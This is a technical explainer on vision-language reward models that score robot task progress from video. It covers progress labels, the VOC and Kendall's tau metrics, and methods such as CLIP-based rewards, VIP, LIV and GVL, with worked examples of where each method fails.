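# Estimating task progress from video with vision-language reward models

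## What a progress score is and what it should measure

A vision-language reward model takes images or video of a robot at work and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns a number that rates how well the work is going. Engineers build it on a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network already trained on huge amounts of images and text. They mostly use the number to train robots that learn by trial and error. It can also be used to sort recorded attempts into good and bad ones, or to raise an alarm when a robot gets stuck.

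Before such models existed, engineers wrote the signal by hand for each task. If the task was to put a bowl on a plate, the formula might combine the distance between the two with a check that the bowl was resting on the plate and the gripper was open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace those formulas with one reusable evaluator.

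The simplest signal is a label of success or failure at the end of the attempt, which is easy to understand but hard to learn from. If a robot makes 300 small movements and knocks the cup off the shelf with the last ten, the "failure" label applies equally to the 290 movements that were fine. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that such a label cannot distinguish an action that advanced the task from one that changed nothing or undid earlier work. The problem is worse in long tasks, where successes are rare and the robot makes many decisions before it gets any useful feedback.

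A progress score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that indicates how far the instructed task has advanced at a given frame of the video.

### The cup and the shelf

Six frames are enough to show a robot lifting a cup towards a shelf, dropping it, picking it up again and finishing the task.

| Frame | Situation | Task state | Success signal | Normalised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cup stands on the table | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
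| 2 | The gripper holds the cup | 0.3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | The cup is nearly at the shelf | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | The cup has fallen back onto the table | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | The gripper has lifted the cup again | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 6 | The cup stands on the shelf | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

A trajectory is the whole recorded sequence, and the policy is the program that chose the robot's actions. The task state is the set of task conditions that hold at a given moment, regardless of the motion that came before. The third column gives a score for the task state. Only the two ends of the scale are fixed. Whether a cup just below the shelf scores 0.6 or 0.7 is a matter of convention, but under any sensible convention the score is lower in frame 4 than in frame 3.

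A success detector detects only whether the goal holds now, so its ideal output is the five zeros and a one in the fourth column. It gives the same zero when the cup is almost there as when it lies on the table. Progress is also harder to estimate than success because a single frame may not show how much of the task is done. If the instruction is to shelve three cups, the first and second grasps can look almost identical, although the robot has done more of the task by the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe progress as a hidden state that depends on both the history and the instruction. Some systems estimate both progress and success. Robometer, a reward model trained on more than a million trajectories (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), has a separate output for each.

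The distinction between a progress score and a value function is subtler, and the literature often blurs it. A reward is the number a learning robot tries to accumulate. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state, which depends on which policy controls the robot. Suppose the reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and the policy still finishes nine times in ten after dropping the cup. The value at frame 4 is then 0.9, while the task state is 0.1. For a policy that cannot pick up a fallen cup, the value at the same frame is 0, though the task state is still 0.1. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that the expected return can stay high after a robot loses what it had achieved, provided that recovery is likely. A progress score that does not drop at frame 4 is therefore wrong, even though a value function that does not drop there may be correct.

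Many papers call progress a "value" because the two coincide under one particular reward, in which the robot receives −1 for every frame until the task is complete. At frame t, an expert who will finish at frame T has a future total reward of −(T − t). Dividing by T and adding 1 gives t/T, the fraction of the video that has passed. This identity holds for an expert on course to finish on time, but it causes problems when people apply it to other attempts.

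### Time as a stand-in for progress

Video does not come with task-state labels, and someone would have to judge each frame to add them, so researchers usually use elapsed time instead. In an expert demonstration, where a skilled operator completes the task in T frames, frame t conventionally gets the progress label t/T, also called normalised time. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines progress as a function that takes an observation and a goal and returns a number from 0 for the initial scene to 1 for a scene that satisfies the goal. It assigns t/T to every frame of an expert demonstration.

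The convention predates its use with VLMs. Becattini, Uricchio and colleagues (2017), in *Am I Done?*, studied videos of people and defined an action's progress as the fraction of its duration that has elapsed. They called it a major strength that the task needs no new annotation. Any dataset that marks where actions begin and end already contains the labels, and nobody has to identify the parts of an action. This is very attractive for robot learning, because laboratories have many successful demonstrations and every frame gets a label.

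The labels still take some work. In some of the datasets used for Robometer, operators kept recording for several frames after the task was done, which would put the label 1.0 on the wrong frame. Liang and colleagues sampled ten trajectories from each source to find where the task ended.

A more serious problem with t/T is that it assumes progress rises by the same amount at every frame. In real tasks, a grasp can complete half the task in an instant, and then the robot may spend several seconds lining the cup up with the shelf while the task state barely changes. Two operators who work at different speeds, or one who pauses, will produce different labels for the same scene. The formula also cannot express a setback. At frame 4 of the table the label is 0.67, higher than at frame 3, even though the cup is back on the table. A failed attempt has no moment of completion for T to mark, so applying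 the formula anyway would give the final frame a label of 1 with the cup on the floor. The Robometer paper calls such labels easy to obtain for expert trajectories and ill-defined for failures. A model trained on them may learn to track elapsed time instead of the state of the task.

This had already happened in research on ordinary video. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) compared three published progress predictors and two simpler networks with a rule that ignores the picture. For the hundredth frame of a new video, the rule returns the average progress of the training videos at their hundredth frame. They also fed the networks random noise in place of the images, so that networks with a memory could use only the number of frames so far. On cooking videos, the networks did at least as well with noise as with real footage.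 On clips of activities such as skiing and dog-walking, the same was true of all but one network, and that one still did worse than the rule. Networks beat the rule only on recordings of gallbladder surgery, where two of them did so by a small margin.

The same methods did use the images in an artificial dataset that the researchers built so that each image directly showed the progress. De Boer and colleagues concluded that the real datasets made the problem ill-posed, and they recommended frame counting as a standard comparison. Their networks were small and lacked the broad pretraining of a VLM, so the result does not carry over directly to VLMs. Robotics researchers still use the comparison as the elapsed-time baseline, which ignores the video and outputs t/T as its score.

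### Value-order correlation

The most common test of a progress score relies almost entirely on these labels, so if they are doubtful, the test is too. Ma and colleagues introduced this test, value-order correlation (VOC), as a simple way to compare scores across many robots and tasks. VOC is the correlation between the ranking of a video's frames by score and the order in which the frames occurred. It is 1 when the scores rise from beginning to end, −1 when they fall throughout, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation to time. Only the order counts, so a model need not produce any particular value, and no one has to label anything by hand. That made it practical to test on 50 robot datasets and another 250 household tasks for two-armed robots.

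For the cup, imagine a perfect score, one that reproduces the task-state column exactly. Ranked from lowest to highest, its six values come out as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6. The time ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Spearman's rank correlation, in the absence of ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a frame and n is the number of frames. The squared differences are 0, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. The elapsed-time baseline has the frames in perfect order and gets 1.0. On this video, VOC prefers a clock to the truth.

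VOC's inventors designed it for expert demonstrations, in which the task advances from start to finish, so a correct score puts the frames in chronological order. They noted that it suits tasks whose steps have one natural sequence and may fail on stirring or wiping. But even on clean demonstrations, a high VOC is weak evidence that a model measures progress. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model can do well on successful trajectories by merely raising its output as time passes, without responding to the task state. It therefore plays the video forwards and then backwards, so that progress reverses in the second half while elapsed time keeps increasing.

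Ma and colleagues also use VOC to judge the trajectory instead of the model. If the model is assumed to be sound, a low VOC marks a poor trajectory, one with fumbles and repeated attempts. On this reading, 0.71 is a good result for the dropped cup. But a mediocre model could also produce 0.71 on a clean demonstration, and VOC alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Published VOC figures also don't always use the same statistic. RoboValue uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on order, while Robometer (Liang et al.) uses Pearson's, which also depends on how closely the scores follow a straight line. Suppose a task advances slowly and then finishes suddenly, with true states of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 1.0. A score that matches these states exactly has a Spearman correlation with time of 1.0 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.79. Pearson's can therefore penalize a correct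 score because the task advanced at an uneven rate, even when nothing went wrong.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, note that VOC can penalise a model for correctly predicting a drop in progress during a mistake. They keep Spearman's formula but replace elapsed time with a target built from human annotations of task stages and errors, which declines while an error lasts. With the task-state column as the target, the perfect score for the cup gets 1.0 and the elapsed-time baseline gets 0.71, whereas VOC gives the reverse. This method requires the human annotation that using t/T was meant to avoid.

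How often this matters depends on where the videos come from. Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 robot episodes, all of which end in success. Annotated mistakes appear in 18 of the 1,953 expert demonstrations of parcel handling and in 66 of the 959 expert demonstrations of scanning and storing medicine bottles. In the other 244 bottle episodes, a learned policy did the work and a person stepped in when it needed correcting. Of these, 179 contain an annotated mistake, nearly three in four. VOC is most defensible on expert data, but a robot that is still learning produces videos much closer to the episodes run by the learned policy.

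### Kendall's tau

VOC looks inside one video. To compare several attempts at the same task, researchers use Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final scores rank better attempts above worse ones. Take every possible pair of attempts. Let C be the number of pairs that the scores put in the right order and D the number they put in the wrong order. For n attempts whose true ranking has no ties,

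τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

This variant is called tau-a. A tie between two scores adds to neither C nor D but still counts in the denominator. Suppose one attempt fails, one is clumsy and incomplete, and one succeeds. Final scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 give a tau of 1. If the clumsy attempt gets 0.95 instead, two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so tau falls to 0.33.

The elapsed-time baseline ends every video at 1.0, so all pairs tie and its tau is 0. Liang and colleagues found this in their survey's benchmark, where the baseline also had a perfect VOC, higher than that of any real model.

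Tau also misses some errors, because it uses only the last score. Suppose a model gives the cup video scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. The scores keep rising when the cup falls, but VOC is 1.0 and the final score matches a perfect model's, so neither metric detects the error. If a robot learns from the change in score between frames, this model will reward it for dropping the cup.

Any progress score therefore raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the score follows the state of the task or a resemblance to success, such as an arm near the shelf or a scene that looks like the end of other successful videos. The second is how the order of the frames affects the score, for example whether the fallen cup would get the same score if nothing in the input showed that the picture came fourth out of six.

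## Scoring frames by resemblance to the goal

The first vision-language reward models scored each frame separately, by how closely it resembled a description or picture of the finished task. The order of the frames doesn't affect these scores, so a fallen cup in frame 4 scores the same as the cup in frame 1 if the two frames look alike. A frame can also resemble success without the task being any closer to completion. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and newer approaches have largely replaced it.

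### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

During training, the networks process large batches of images with captions. For a caption l and its own image o, training minimises

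−log( exp S(o, l) / average of exp S(o′, l) over the images o′ in the batch ),

where S measures how similar two embeddings are. This turns the arrows of matching pairs towards each other and those of mismatched pairs apart. The networks only have to pick out the right image among mostly unrelated ones. For the caption "a cup on a shelf", recognising a cup and a shelf is usually enough, because few batches also contain a cup underneath a shelf.

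The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With g for the embedding of the instruction and s for the embedding of the camera image, the reward is

R = (g · s) / (|g| |s|).

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses this number as the reward without training CLIP further, a method called VLM-RM. CLIP encodes the instruction once, and each new camera image then needs one pass through the image network. The robot receives the reward at every time step, so it collects the most by reaching the described state quickly and staying there. The number is not strictly a progress score, because it is not fixed at 0 for the initial scene or at 1 for the finished task.

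### The right objects in the wrong place

An invented example shows where cosine similarity goes wrong. Suppose embeddings have four entries, for the presence of a cup, the presence of a shelf, the cup being on the shelf, and the background. The instruction "a cup on a shelf" has the embedding (3, 3, 1, 0). The third entry is small because the relation contributed little to matching captions with images. The α columns show the reward at different correction strengths, where α = 0 is plain cosine similarity.

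| Picture | Embedding | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the shelf | (3, 3, 1, 2) | 0.909 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Cup on the table below the shelf | (3, 3, 0, 2) | 0.880 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Cup on the shelf, partly hidden by the gripper | (2, 3, 1, 2) | 0.865 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
| Shelf without a cup | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0.573 | 0.881 | 0.983 |

With plain cosine similarity, the frame with the cup on the table scores 0.880, only 0.029 below success. It scores higher than a frame of the finished task in which the gripper hides part of the cup. A robot that learned from this reward would gain a lot of reward by keeping both objects in view and very little more by putting the cup on the shelf.

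Rocamonde and colleagues' correction uses a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. For a kneeling robot the baseline is "a humanoid robot", and for the cup it could be "a cup and a shelf", with the embedding (3, 3, 0, 0). After scaling all embeddings to length 1, let L be the line through the baseline b and the goal g. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ |α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g|²,

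where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to the image embedding. The difference between the image and the goal has one part along the line and another at right angles to it. The formula keeps the part along the line and shrinks the other by a factor of 1 − α. With α = 0 it reduces to cosine similarity, because ½|s − g|² equals 1 − s · g for arrows of length 1. With α = 1 it discards every difference except the one between the two sentences.

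In the table, α = 0.5 puts all four pictures in a sensible order. With α = 1, the shelf without a cup scores higher than the cup on the table, because the correction removes most of the information about whether there is a cup. Rocamonde and colleagues likewise found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme. The correction can only help if the text network gives the two sentences different embeddings, and for a relation such as "on" or "under" that difference may be tiny.

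### What a robot learned from CLIP alone

Rocamonde and colleagues began with two standard toy problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. CLIP's reward was highest when the pole stood upright, and training succeeded. They could not train a successful policy for the hill problem with its usual line-drawing graphics, but after they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, the success rate reached 100% for most values of α. They suggest that the original graphics were too unlike the photographs in CLIP's training data.

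The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and one-sentence descriptions of eight poses. An attempt counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The robot learned five poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It reached 64% for hands on hips and 0% for both crossed arms and standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. CLIP probably could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, which looks much like both.

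These results depended heavily on the simulator's textures, the camera angle and the size of the model. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original appearance, 91% with more realistic textures and 100% once the camera had a better angle. Of four CLIP models, only the largest succeeded at kneeling at all, although agreement with human labels improved steadily with size. The eight-pose experiment used no baseline correction. In a separate test on kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for small models.

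Poses also suit this method because "a humanoid robot kneeling" describes the whole picture, whereas "the cup is on the shelf" depends on a few pixels where two objects meet. Success with poses is therefore weak evidence that the same reward would work for handling objects.

### Comparing a whole video

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores video instead of single images. It uses S3D, a network trained on instructional videos of people with matching text, which produces one embedding for a whole clip. RoboCLIP records an attempt of 128 frames, reduces it to 32, and computes the dot product of its embedding and the embedding of the task, which can be a sentence or a single demonstration video. The robot receives this product as its reward at the last step and zero at all earlier steps.

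In three simulated tasks (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button), robots trained on a sentence earned more than twice the true task reward of two imitation methods that each had one demonstration. In a simulated kitchen, robots learned to move a kettle and open two cabinets from one demonstration video per task. They also copied the style of the demonstration. In one video the arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet, and the trained robot twirled too, missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The embedding evidently contained a good deal about motion, which helps with imitation but is not part of the task state.

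Sontakke and colleagues also tried a still-image CLIP model on the last frame of each attempt and found no useful signal. This seems to contradict the humanoid results, but the two experiments differed in their tasks, how often the robot received a reward, and possibly the size of the CLIP model, so they do not show whether video is necessary.

RoboCLIP still gives all its feedback at the end, so the problem of the 290 good movements before the cup falls remains. In their 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues accordingly class it with models that judge outcomes rather than progress. In harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing the job, and it needed additional training on a demonstration with recorded actions. Sontakke and colleagues also chose the best version of each policy using the true task reward, which is usually unavailable outside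 a simulator.

### Rewards for things that did not happen

A false positive is a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how easily cosine similarity produces them. They took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched, by reversing the trajectory, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two steps or removing one. The altered pairs still scored high, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the models on expert trajectories from the same environments.

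They then trained agents in three games where success is rare: Montezuma's Revenge; Minigrid, a grid world; and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Pixl2R scores the current frame, while ELLM- scores changes along the trajectory. The novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no language.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
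|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Agents trained with either similarity reward did worse in every game than agents with no added reward, although the difference for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge was negligible. In that game, agents collected rewards all over the map, including for falling off cliffs.

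To find out which kind of error was responsible, Huang and colleagues introduced errors into an otherwise perfect reward in two ways. One version omitted some of the rewards the agent had earned. The other gave every earned reward plus a small bonus of 0.1 at places unrelated to the task. The undeserved bonuses hurt learning more. An agent that has received credit for an unfinished step still has to go back and do it, so the reward overstates how close the agent is to the goal.

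Their remedy, BiMI, pays a single reward when similarity passes a high threshold, which they set using pairs known to match. It also reduces the reward for any instruction that seems to be fulfilled suspiciously often:

R = max(1[similarity ≥ threshold] − p(l), 0).

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p(l) is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training at which instruction l passed the threshold. This reward helped greatly in Minigrid, and in Montezuma's Revenge when combined with the novelty bonus. In Crafter, every version with a similarity reward did worse than the version with no added reward. BiMI also gives up the graded signal that made similarity attractive, since it gives only one reward per instruction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their games, with long tasks and very rare rewards, may exaggerate the harm. The games also look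 nothing like a robot's camera images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robots.

### Training distance to behave like a value function

CLIP is not trained on sequences of events, so its embedding of a scene halfway through a task need not lie halfway between its embeddings of the start and the goal. VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training) addresses this by training the embedding on video. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) used about 72,000 first-person clips of people's everyday activities, without robot data or text. The user specifies a task with a picture of the goal.

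Under the familiar reward of −1 per step, a frame's value is minus the number of steps left, except that VIP counts later steps slightly less. VIP has no separate network for this value. It defines the value as −d(o, g), where d is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the current frame o and the goal image g. If the distances are right, each frame is one step further from the goal than the next frame o′, or

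d(o, g) = 1 + γ · d(o′, g).

The discount factor γ is 0.98. For the last four frames of a clip, this gives distances of 2.94, 1.98, 1 and 0.

Training treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and minimises

(1 − γ) · E[d(o₀, g)] + log E[exp(1 + γ · d(o′, g) − d(o, g))],

where o₀ is the first frame, o and o′ are neighbouring frames, and E is an average over clips. The first term pulls the beginning of the clip towards its end. In the second, the exponent is zero when o is exactly as far away as it should be and positive when it is too close, so minimising this term pushes earlier frames outwards. The exponential gives the most weight to the largest errors. Together, the two terms spread the frames out so that the distance to the goal shrinks along the clip. No one has to label anything, but the method assumes that the people in the videos were heading for the last frame by a fairly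 direct route.

The robot's reward for each step is the decrease in distance to the goal image g, d(o, g) − d(o′, g), where o and o′ are the frames before and after the step. Ma and colleagues tested VIP with this reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles, using a planner that tries out action sequences and picks the one with the best score. VIP's success rate rose to 44% as the planner considered more sequences. With other embeddings, more planning often made the results worse, because the planner found scenes that scored well without solving the task.

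A real robot learned each task from about 20 to 30 recorded attempts, using VIP's reward to give more weight to useful movements. Compared with imitating all movements equally, this raised success from 20% to 90% at folding a towel and from 10% to 60% at placing a toy melon on a plate. These percentages are rough because each task had only ten trials, but success improved on all four tasks.

### Why a detour looks like a loss

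In recordings from the same robot, most of them successful demonstrations, the distance to the goal increased at 24% of steps when measured with VIP and at 44% with CLIP's image embedding, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of these increases are noise, but others come from movements that the task requires.

If the gripper has a poor hold on the cup just below the shelf, it has to put the cup down, back off and grasp it again before it can finish. If the distances to the goal image along the way are 10, 14, 12 and 3, the rewards are −4, +2 and +9. They add up to 7, the same as for a direct path from 10 to 3, so the total reward does not penalise the detour. But a robot that plans only a short way ahead may count the −4 without the later gains. The planner in VIP's kitchen tests looked 12 steps ahead and ranked each sequence by the distance at its final frame, so keeping the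 bad grip scores better if a regrasp takes longer than that.

Liang and colleagues note in their survey that scoring frames by the distance between embeddings can count a retreat before a regrasp as lost progress. A retreating gripper looks less like the goal, and an embedding computed from one picture may not show that the grip is bad. But if the robot cannot finish without a new grasp, backing off reduces the number of steps that remain, so a perfect value function should assign the retreat a higher value.

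VIP's distance is also symmetric, which implies that moving something from the table to the shelf takes as long as moving it back. This is roughly true for a cup but not for spilled water. Ma and colleagues mention this limitation but did not see it affect their results.

### Adding language, and a test on robot videos

A goal image is awkward to supply because someone must arrange the finished scene and photograph it. *LIV* (Language-Image Value learning; Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends VIP to goals written as sentences. It starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on 90,000 annotated video segments of people in kitchens. Its training objective is the sum of VIP's objective, with a rescaled cosine similarity in place of the negative distance, and CLIP's objective, applied to the last frame of each segment and its annotation. This is meant to line up earlier frames along a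 path to the last frame, which the annotation describes, so that the sentence can replace the goal image.

On some robot videos the score behaved as intended. In one, a robot put a hat on a bottle, and the distance to the goal rose briefly when the robot lifted the hat higher than necessary. Ma and colleagues took this rise as a sign of a poor movement. They were right in this case, but the distance could also rise if the robot had to lift the hat over an obstacle.

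LIV's scores were weakest when the goal was given in language. In a simulated kitchen, a planner using these scores succeeded in 1.3% of trials with the right sentence and 1.0% with a random one. After LIV was trained further on demonstrations from that kitchen, success rose to 20% with the right sentence and fell to 0% with a random one. With R3M, an earlier embedding trained partly to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, the planner succeeded in 8.8% of trials with the right sentence and 12.1% with a random one, because R3M's score favoured any large visible change.

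In 2024, Ma and colleagues ran a broader test comparing LIV with their newer method, GVL, which prompts a general-purpose VLM to score shuffled frames. They measured VOC on 20 trajectories from each of the 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. On datasets with instructions, LIV's scores were in close to random order. For datasets without instructions, they used the last frame of each video as the goal image, and LIV did much better, with GVL only slightly ahead.

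The good result with image goals is less impressive because the goal image came from the same video, with the same camera, lighting and background. As the arm moves, each frame tends to look more like the final one simply because it is closer in time. An embedding that measured only visual similarity could therefore get a high VOC without any information about the task. The two results also come from different datasets, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of language alone. Still, near-random order on instructed tasks is a serious failure for a model meant to score progress from a sentence. Yecheng Jason Ma was the first author of both the comparison and LIV.

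### What replaced similarity scores

Liang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes CLIP-style scoring as the early stage of the field. Recent models such as ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer train on robot data from many tasks and learn from both successful and failed attempts. Some newer systems still compare embeddings but use more specific reference points, so that a small but decisive change is less likely to be lost in the average over the whole image. SPARTA uses the outlines of tracked objects, and HiRE uses examples of both successful and failed states. Other methods remain training-free but replace CLIP with larger VLMs that can process a whole video and answer questions about it in words.

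## Asking a frozen model to score shuffled frames

A large VLM can take many frames of an attempt at once and reply in text, so the simplest way to get a progress score is to ask for one. Generative Value Learning (GVL), introduced by Ma and colleagues in 2024, does this with a frozen model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in most of their experiments), so it relies entirely on the prompt. Newer methods have overtaken GVL, but researchers still compare their methods with it and still run into the problem it was meant to solve.

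### The procedure

1. Take 30 frames from the video.
2. Put the first frame at the top of the prompt and state that the task is 0% complete there.
3. Shuffle the remaining frames and add them, with a note that their order is random.
4. Ask the model for a short description of each frame, followed by a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for the instructed task.
5. Put the percentages back in chronological order.

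For the six frames of the cup, the prompt might start with frame 1 and continue with frames 5, 3, 6, 2 and 4. A perfect model would score those last five frames 50, 60, 100, 30 and 10. With frame 1 at 0, the scores in the original order are 0, 30, 60, 10, 50 and 100. The drop at frame 4 remains because nothing in the prompt shows that this picture came fourth.

A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, so each percentage can depend on all the pictures and on the percentages already written. For frames o₁, …, o_T in their original order and an instruction l, the score of frame t is

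v_t = VLM(o₁, …, o_T; v₁, …, v_{t−1}; l).

GVL applies a random permutation σ to frames 2 to T and supplies the first frame separately:

v_σ(2), …, v_σ(T) = VLM(o_σ(2), …, o_σ(T); l, o₁).

The first frame serves as an anchor. Many robot videos look just as plausible in reverse, so a fully shuffled set might not show which end was the start.

Scoring the frames together works much better than scoring them separately. When Ma and colleagues gave the model one frame at a time, the average VOC (the rank correlation between scores and time) was −0.08 on a sample from RT-1, a large set of demonstrations by human operators. The full method reached 0.74. Much of GVL's signal therefore seems to come from comparing the frames of one video with each other. As a result, 60% in one attempt may not be as far along as 60% in another.

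In the few-shot variant, the prompt also includes one or more solved examples. Each is a shuffled demonstration with M frames o′ and their correct percentages v′:

v_σ(2), …, v_σ(T) = VLM(o_σ(2), …, o_σ(T); l, o₁ | shuffled pairs (o′₁, v′₁), …, (o′_M, v′_M)).

The "correct" percentages are normalised time, so the examples bring back the t/T labels that the plain version does without.

### Rising numbers

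Without shuffling, the model output steadily rising percentages for almost any video. When plotted together, the curves fell along a few straight upward lines. For the cup, the output would be something like 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which matches the elapsed-time baseline but takes much more computation. Ma and colleagues suggest that VLMs learn this pattern from training on videos whose frames are always in order, but they did not test that explanation.

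Putting the frames in order makes failed attempts harder to distinguish from successful ones by VOC. The distribution of VOC values was largely the same for successes and failures when the frames were in order, but clearly different when they were shuffled, with the values for failures spread evenly over the range. An ordered prompt can therefore produce a higher VOC than a shuffled one while providing less information about the task.

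A swapped-instruction test, which scores one video under its own instruction and under those of other tasks, gave a similar result. Ma and colleagues paired the videos of 13 two-armed tasks with all 13 instructions. With the frames in their original order, VOC was high whatever the instruction. With the frames shuffled, the matching instruction got the highest VOC for 9 of the 13 tasks. In many mismatched pairs, the model refused to give percentages and replied that the frames had nothing to do with the instruction. These refusals are weak evidence that the percentages follow the instruction, because noticing that a video contains no laptop is much easier than judging how far a laptop has closed.

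Other groups have reproduced the rising scores. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios et al., 2025), an open reimplementation and benchmark, found the same reliance on frame order in newer closed models and used shuffled frames in all later tests. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza et al., 2025) also found that scores rose steadily with ordered frames, even when the robot stalled or lost progress.

Shuffling the frames does not help every model. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a GVL-style prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and found that ordered frames worked better than shuffled ones. They used 500 short simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects, and had the model score each video under the correct instruction and under one that named the other object. With the correct instruction, VOC was 0.64. With the wrong one, the scores did not rise for 90% of the video's duration.

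On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, the same model had the opposite fault. With ordered frames, its score stayed constant in 95% of ten-step stretches. Shuffling cut that share to about 70%, but neither version picked out useful training data well. Hu and colleagues put every frame in the prompt, about 390 on average instead of GVL's 30, which may explain some of the flatness. Still, shuffling remedies a fault that only some models have, so anyone using a new model has to check for it.

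### Two-armed tasks and solved examples

Ma and colleagues scored two expert demonstrations of each of the 250 two-armed tasks, which include folding a dress and removing three gears from a board. These tasks are harder than those in Open X-Embodiment, which are mostly short and one-armed.

Without examples, GVL had a median VOC of 0.12, and a little over 60% of the videos had a positive VOC. This was only slightly better than random order on tasks of this difficulty. One solved example of the same task raised the median to 0.37 and the share of videos with a positive VOC to 90%. On 13 tasks with plenty of data, the average VOC kept rising with up to five examples, or 150 frames.

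Examples also helped when they showed a person's hands doing the task or, to a lesser extent, a robot doing a different task. Ma and colleagues point out that even an example of a different task shows the model the answer format and gives it a general notion of progress. It also shows that the expected numbers climb evenly from start to finish. A higher VOC after one example may therefore mean that the model has copied the labelling convention, and tests on expert demonstrations cannot distinguish this from a better understanding of the task.

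The benefit was less dependable in later tests. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) ran GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten sets of expert videos from BridgeData V2, a collection of everyday manipulation tasks. With an example from one toy-kitchen setting, VOC rose on four sets and fell on six. On the toy-kitchen tasks themselves, it fell from 0.27 to 0.25.

### Ranking datasets

Ma and colleagues also took a low VOC as a sign of poor data and ranked the datasets in Open X-Embodiment by average VOC. Demonstrations by human operators with fixed cameras ranked near the top. Data that robots collected on their own, through scripted or random movements, ranked lower, with RoboNet close to the bottom at −0.85. They thought the ranking matched human intuition well.

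They also published a ranking with GPT-4o in place of Gemini, and Schroeder and colleagues later reran GVL with both models on a new random selection of videos. (A dash marks a dataset missing from that ranking.)

| Dataset | Ma et al., Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ma et al., GPT-4o | Schroeder et al., Gemini 1.5 Pro | Schroeder et al., GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Dobb-E | 0.53 | – | 0.49 | 0.57 |
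| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| DROID | −0.01 | – | 0.00 | – |
| D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 0.37 |

Only the upper half of the table is stable. RoboNet's −0.85 is also suspicious, because a model that can't work out the order of the frames should score near 0. Putting them in reverse order takes as much information as putting them in the right order. Ma and colleagues mention elsewhere that refusals and answers in the wrong format appear in their results as a VOC of −1. If the other RoboNet videos averaged 0, about 85% of the dataset's videos must have produced no usable answer. One dataset averaged exactly −1 with both models, which is hard to explain without such failures. The lowest scores therefore probably reflect how often the model failed to give a usable answer more than how badly the robots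 moved.

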